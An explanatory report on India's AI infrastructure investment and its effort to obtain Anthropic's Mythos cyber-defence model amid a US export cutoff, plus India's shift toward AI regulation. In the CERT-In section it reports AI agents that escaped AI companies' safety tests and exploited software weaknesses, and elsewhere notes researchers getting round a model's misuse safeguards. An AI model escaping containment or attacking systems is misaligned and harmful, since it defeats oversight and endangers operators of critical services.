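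The ministry's long-term answer is an Indian GPU. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, said in November 2026 that India aimed to develop one within two years, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). That fits the ministry's earlier timetable. India has approved ten semiconductor units, as IANS (2026) reported in March, but even with a working design, a factory in Taiwan or South Korea would probably still have to manufacture the GPU. India also plans to commercialise its SHAKTI and VEGA processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*, but these are general-purpose processors and cannot replace GPUs for training large models.

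### How much money is it really?

The pledges by Google, Microsoft and Amazon total either $45.2 billion or $80.5 billion, depending on which Amazon plan is counted. The lower total includes Amazon's $12.7 billion plan for cloud computing. The higher total is the sum of commitments listed by the brokerage ICICI Securities, according to ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026). It includes Amazon's $48 billion plan for all its Indian businesses, including warehouses and deliveries.

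Amazon says that just over $21 billion of the $48 billion is for AI and cloud infrastructure. The $80.5 billion therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

| Pledge | $ billion | Years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2026–2030 | Data centres, cables, energy |
| Microsoft | 17.5 | 2026–2029 | Data centres, training, operations |
| Amazon, AI and cloud | 21 | 2026–2030 | Data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad |
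| Amazon, other businesses | 27 | 2026–2030 | Online shopping, deliveries and the rest |

About $53.5 billion is the fairest total for AI and cloud computing. Even this is generous, since it includes Microsoft's training and staff.

Nothing in the table appears twice, but some of the sums may overlap. Amazon's $12.7 billion commitment dates from May 2023 and runs to 2030 (*AWS’s long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores*, 2023). Only $13 billion of the newer $21 billion is additional, so the other $8 billion or so is probably what remained of the 2023 plan. Adding $12.7 billion to $21 billion would probably count that part twice. Adding Adani's or Airtel's spending in Visakhapatnam to Google's could also count the same buildings twice.

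The ratings company Crisil has a lower forecast for the whole country. It expects more than Rs 3 lakh crore (Rs 3 trillion, or about $32 billion at late-2026 exchange rates) of data-centre investment over four financial years, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026). It also expects capacity to rise five-fold to 7.5 GW by March 2030.

Crisil's forecast works out at about Rs 50,000 crore, or just over $5 billion, for each new gigawatt. That is too little to include a full set of AI chips. Crisil is probably counting only land, buildings and power equipment, while the technology companies also count the computing equipment inside. If so, its forecast does not contradict the pledges. Crisil also found that long-term contracts already cover nearly half of the new capacity, which suggests that much of the demand is real.

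Much less exists so far. India has about 1.5 GW of data-centre capacity today across all companies and uses, judging by Crisil's figures. Google has a construction site, while Microsoft and Amazon already run large data centres in India. None of the three seems to have published how much of its newest pledge it has spent. The firmest figure is for Microsoft's earlier $3 billion pledge, but it was only a forecast that the company would finish on time.

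### What India gives in return

In the budget for 2026–27, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services from data centres in India. ICICI Securities describes the exempt income as "all international revenues routed through Indian-based data centres". To serve customers in India, the foreign companies have to sell through an Indian reseller, whose profits India can tax.

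India also taxes the company that runs the data centre. If it belongs to the same group as the foreign cloud company, the two could agree on an artificially low price for its services and leave almost no profit in India. The budget therefore set a profit margin of 15 per cent of costs, which tax officials will accept without dispute. A data-centre company with costs of Rs 100 crore would bill its foreign parent Rs 115 crore and pay tax on Rs 15 crore. At a company tax rate of about 25 per cent, India would collect nearly Rs 4 crore.

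Google and Microsoft made their pledges before the budget, so the tax holiday cannot be the whole reason for them, although both companies may have expected something like it. Sitharaman attended Google's launch in October 2025, and Vaishnaw thanked her there for supporting data centres. Amazon pledged its extra $13 billion after the budget.

The terms of Andhra Pradesh's package are harder to establish. The best-known estimate comes from a political rival, Priyank Kharge, the IT minister of neighbouring Karnataka. In October 2025 he said Andhra Pradesh was giving Google incentives worth Rs 22,000 crore (about $2.5 billion at the time), including cheaper land and water and a refund of state sales tax. That would be about a sixth of what Google plans to spend. Karnataka competes for the same investments, so Kharge had a reason to make the deal look expensive.

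### Objections in Visakhapatnam

Residents have campaigned against Google's project with posters saying people "cannot drink data", according to New Vision's *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026). Excavators are clearing forest and farmland, and the Adavivaram campus is in a reservoir's catchment. Opponents have also brought legal challenges over water and a nearby wildlife sanctuary, while the state says the project follows the rules (Pandey, *Google's $15 Billion Andhra Pradesh Data Centre Project Faces Water, Wildlife Concerns*). Activists want a moratorium on new data centres across Andhra Pradesh until there is better evidence of their effects.

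Alexander Smith, Google's head of infrastructure and energy for the region, answered the complaints in The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026). He conceded that Google's own assessment had found pressure on the local water supply. He said the company chose air cooling for that reason and would, by 2030, replace 120 per cent of the fresh water it used for other purposes. Air cooling is a substantial response to the concern about water. The 120 per cent target is weaker, because it applies across Google's operations and does not guarantee that the water will return to Visakhapatnam.

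Air cooling usually needs more electricity than evaporative cooling, so it may make the power problem worse. Smith said that Google "fully funds" the grid upgrades its sites require and plans new clean energy projects nearby. This should keep the cost of the upgrades off other customers' bills, but the region still has to secure enough power. Crisil expects that by the 2030 financial year, the capacity of Visakhapatnam's data centres will equal about 80 per cent of the city's current peak demand. Without Google's figures for each site, residents cannot easily check whether the planned supply will be enough.

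Jobs are another point of dispute. Building a data centre takes far more workers than running one. Google's ground-breaking announcement lists training places and help for small businesses, including support for more than 10,000 women entrepreneurs, but gives no number for permanent jobs.

### Will Indian developers get more computing power?

A data centre in India gives Indian developers more computing capacity only if its owner rents it to them at a price they can afford. Google says the Visakhapatnam hub will run its own products, such as Search, Gemini and YouTube, and serve paying cloud customers, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*. Smith argued that more capacity would help developers build voice tools in Indian languages, and gave the example of Sarvam, which uses Google's Gemma models. But Sarvam would be one of many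 customers, and the tax holiday rewards sales to customers abroad.

Google's TPUs in India already let businesses and public bodies train and run Gemini models without sending data out of the country, according to Construction World's *Google Expands AI Infrastructure Across India*. This helps banks and hospitals with strict data rules, but does much less for start-ups that cannot afford commercial prices and still need the subsidised computing pool.

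MeitY could change this by securing a reserved share of the new data centres. Five per cent of one gigawatt would run about 33,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, nearly as many chips as the shared pool has now. Kurian's reported promise to connect Google's new capacity to the pool is the closest the ministry has come to securing such a share, but neither side has published a figure or a date for it.

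## What happened when India sought access to Anthropic's most powerful models?

CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in November 2026, more than six months after the IT ministry (MeitY) began asking for it. In June, a US order had blocked foreign users from the company's two newest models for over two weeks. MeitY responded by testing software with weaker models and speeding up work on Indian models. Over the same months, the ministry dropped its view that India didn't need a general AI law.

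### Why India wanted Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to the company, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of a public release, eleven large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 others would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). No Indian company was among them.

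The government turned first to the banks, which Vaishnaw and the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met in April. Sitharaman told the Indian Banks' Association to strengthen its defences, and the government set up a panel under Challa Srinivasulu Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, to assess the risk. Hundreds of millions of Indians depend on digital payments, and banks cannot easily take their systems offline for repairs. If an attacker and a bank learn of the same flaw on the same day, the attacker can probably act first.

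Early access to Mythos would give Indian defenders a head start, so MeitY opened talks with Anthropic and with the US government. Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, also sought access.

### What sovereign hosting would and would not protect

In May officials also asked Anthropic to run its Claude models on computers in India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*, which cites the news site Moneycontrol. The officials argued that banks, telecoms companies and other critical services could not rely on systems under foreign jurisdiction. Anthropic gave no assurance that it would agree.

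Storing data in India protects it less than processing it there. OpenAI has offered Indian storage since May 2025, but Outlook Business reports that its models still ran on servers overseas. Sovereign hosting would move the processing to India too. A bank could then have a model check its software without sending the code abroad, and Indian courts would have authority over the computers. But American law can require an American company to hand over data it controls abroad, so the protection would depend largely on who ran the servers.

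Hosting the model in India would not stop an attacker abroad who had a similar one. It also would not have protected India from the US government's June order, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, including an Indian official using Mythos on a server in Mumbai. Anthropic also had reason to hesitate, because it considered the model too dangerous to release and would have had to place a copy in another country's data centres.

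### Access in early June, then a cutoff

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not name the countries, but the Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, included India in its list, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* put the number of Indian organisations in single digits and said they came from both government and business. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations disclosed the names.

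A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to warn customers in India or elsewhere.

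Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could produce the same results. If so, the order kept very little from attackers while cutting off many legitimate users. Anthropic is defending its own product here, though it also says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

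Anthropic's older models stayed available, so an Indian organisation already using Mythos Preview could in principle have kept its access. Aryan (2026) reported in *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* that Indian agencies had briefly used Anthropic's latest models before the order. That may mean only Fable 5, which was open to the public for those three days.

Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that within days the government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The think tank's recommendations could lead to a larger IndiaAI Mission or a new programme. The government also wanted more data centres so that processing would stay in India.

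### Krishnan's objection in Washington

Krishnan raised the order with American officials in late June, while in Washington for the second summit of Pax Silica. This is an American-led group of countries that want to make the AI supply chain, from energy and chips to models, less dependent on any single source. He told reporters on 25 June that India had asked how Washington saw the matter, because a technology meant for wide use could not come with "abrupt cutoffs". He said American officials had explained how "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

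The assurance is hard to rely on. It comes from Krishnan's summary of a conversation, and he did not say who counted as a trusted partner or what the US government would do if it had a new security concern.

The next day Washington allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, but only to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Washington lifted the export controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence, the technology site 9to5Mac reported. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on how to release future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government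 standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, including in India, but Mythos 5 did not return for partners outside the United States. Gupta attributed this to export restrictions that the US government had kept on Mythos 5. Anthropic, however, says that the controls on both models had ended and that it was still "coordinating" wider access with the US government. The difference matters to India because an export order is a legal document that a foreign government can at least read and argue with, whereas from July India was waiting for an approval whose criteria neither Anthropic nor the US government seems to have published.

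### Testing software without Mythos

On 3 July Krishnan told an industry conference on cybersecurity that India would not wait. CERT-In had set up an isolated testing environment, which officials called a "war room". Staff there used other AI models to find and fix flaws in important software. Krishnan called this a "dry run" for Mythos because it let staff work out procedures in advance. He also urged government departments to reserve at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets for cybersecurity.

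Reports disagree about how good the substitutes were. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports Krishnan as saying that existing models could do 60 to 70 per cent of the testing. Gupta quotes him directly from the same conference as saying that they were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". Ten days later, the news agency behind the Prokerala report also gave the figure as a share of Mythos's capabilities, in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), so Krishnan almost certainly meant capability.

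The number is a rough impression, and Krishnan named neither the models nor the test behind the comparison. A model that is 65 per cent as capable might find nearly all the ordinary flaws in a program and almost none of the subtle ones. The ordinary flaws are worth fixing, but CERT-In would learn little from a list of them about what an attacker with a Mythos-class model could still find.

MeitY also planned a command centre to coordinate how central and state governments respond to AI-driven attacks. Officials told Aryan that it would probably include people from universities and frontier AI companies, and that a new AI law would give it powers.

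On 13 July, the government denied that MeitY had told ministries not to deploy OpenAI's and Anthropic's security tools. Krishnan described access to Mythos as a priority the same day. The denial was broader than the story it answered, and said that MeitY had not restricted ministries' use of either company at all, according to Webindia123. A secret ban would have been odd, since the ministry was lobbying Washington for one of the tools.

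### CERT-In's slow start

On 6 October, Anthropic moved Project Glasswing's members into a larger scheme with three levels of access. Security teams can apply to the scheme, which includes newer versions of Mythos. CERT-In probably gained access under this scheme, though neither side has described the arrangement.

By then CERT-In had a more immediate reason to want better tools. On 15 October it warned about attacks by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Criminals ran some of the agents, while others had escaped from AI companies' safety tests, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). Both kinds had exploited old and well-known weaknesses, which suggests that much of India's exposure comes from flaws that organisations could find without Mythos but have put off fixing.

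On 3 November, ministry sources confirmed that CERT-In had access to Claude Mythos. They said the agency would send material to the model slowly. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* quotes their reason: "the cure should not be worse than the problem". The agency began with limited data in an isolated environment.

This caution is sensible. Testing government software with an American company's model may mean showing that company the code. The results are sensitive too, since a long list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. CERT-In would gain little from finding more flaws than Indian organisations can repair.

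### How could India avoid another cutoff?

**A formal status as a trusted partner** would replace case-by-case decisions. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask for the same treatment as American allies, or at least for published rules based on Pax Silica. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of AI&Beyond, warned that without such rules access could become a bargaining chip in other disputes. But Washington would still write the rules and could change them. The June order made no exception for allies, so even the highest status might not have helped. India also might not get that status, since the Biden administration's abandoned chip rule had placed it in the middle group.

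**Open-weight models**, which anyone can download, would stay on Indian computers whatever the US government decided, and India could adapt them freely. Indian companies were already considering two Chinese families, GLM and Qwen, partly because they cost less. Bindra cautioned that the United States might read wide use of Chinese models as a political signal. Relying on a Chinese model to inspect critical Indian software could also be a security risk, although running it on an isolated computer in India would at least keep the code in the country. If the best open models fall well short of Mythos, India would remain behind the strongest attackers.

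Companies that switch to another model have to test it, retrain staff and sometimes get regulators' approval, so many would not return to Anthropic soon even if access became reliable. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want dependable rules as much as India does.

**Indian models** would give India the most control, but they would take the longest to build and would still depend on foreign chips. Security is a particularly hard place to start because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, whereas a model that answers questions about crop insurance can be two years behind the best and still be useful. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. An Indian equivalent that arrived later would face attackers who already had something as good.

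India can combine these options. Open-weight models on Indian computers are available now and look like the best way to protect services that must keep running. India still needs access to the strongest foreign models for the hardest security work, so the negotiations with Washington remain worthwhile.

### The turn towards regulation

Before Mythos, MeitY was in no hurry to regulate AI. A committee it set up in July 2025 was told to build on existing laws, according to PIB, the government's press office. This led to the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November, which set out principles and said a general AI law was unnecessary. Their foreword noted that a few global players held most of the world's computing power, data and models, but gave this as a reason for the IndiaAI Mission. "Regulation is not the priority today," Krishnan told Aryan,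 adding that the government would legislate if the need arose. In December 2025 MeitY still preferred to use its existing data-protection and technology laws, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations* (2025).

The first signs of a change came in June 2026, when Vaishnaw suggested that India might need new legislation. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a column from an association of privacy professionals, noted the shift. In early July Krishnan said that existing laws had dealt with AI's first problems but might not be enough for the next ones, according to Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026). On 9 July Krishnan said that the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting.

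The officials' stated reasons were cyberattacks and deepfakes. The arrival of Mythos in April is a more plausible cause than the American order, because it showed how quickly a new model could create a risk that the guidelines did not cover. An Indian law could not have stopped Washington from cutting off Fable 5.

Vaishnaw went further on 8 October at the launch of a World Bank report on AI. He said the time had come to regulate and promised a consultation paper within a month, according to Business Today's *'Time has come'* (2026). It would cover safety, deepfakes, skills and ways to ensure no one was left behind. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) reported that he argued a law could not work alone and called for a "techno-legal" approach, combining legal rules with technical tools. Industry would have to take primary responsibility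 for dealing with the risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that he said on 23 October that those risks now justified a law.

Little is known about what the law would require from developers of frontier models. "Primary responsibility" could mean legal duties with penalties, or something close to the voluntary commitments companies made in February. MeitY has not said whether developers would have to test models before release, report serious incidents or give Indian authorities early access. Anthropic has already promised the US government early access to models that matter for national security, and reports of significant misuse. India could ask for the same. It has some leverage now that Anthropic has an office in Bengaluru and a large Indian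 market, but it also wants the company's help.

The telecoms regulator has been more specific, proposing in late October that operators adopt board-approved AI policies, set up safety committees and report serious AI incidents. Ministry sources supported this approach in November, because a regulator can be strict with one high-risk industry, whereas "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". This suggests that MeitY's own rules may be fairly light, and that the tougher duties may fall on banks, telecoms operators and other businesses that use AI.

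MeitY missed its deadline of early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, amid concern about AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This announcement came a month after the deadline, so it can't explain why the ministry missed it, though it could justify revising the paper.
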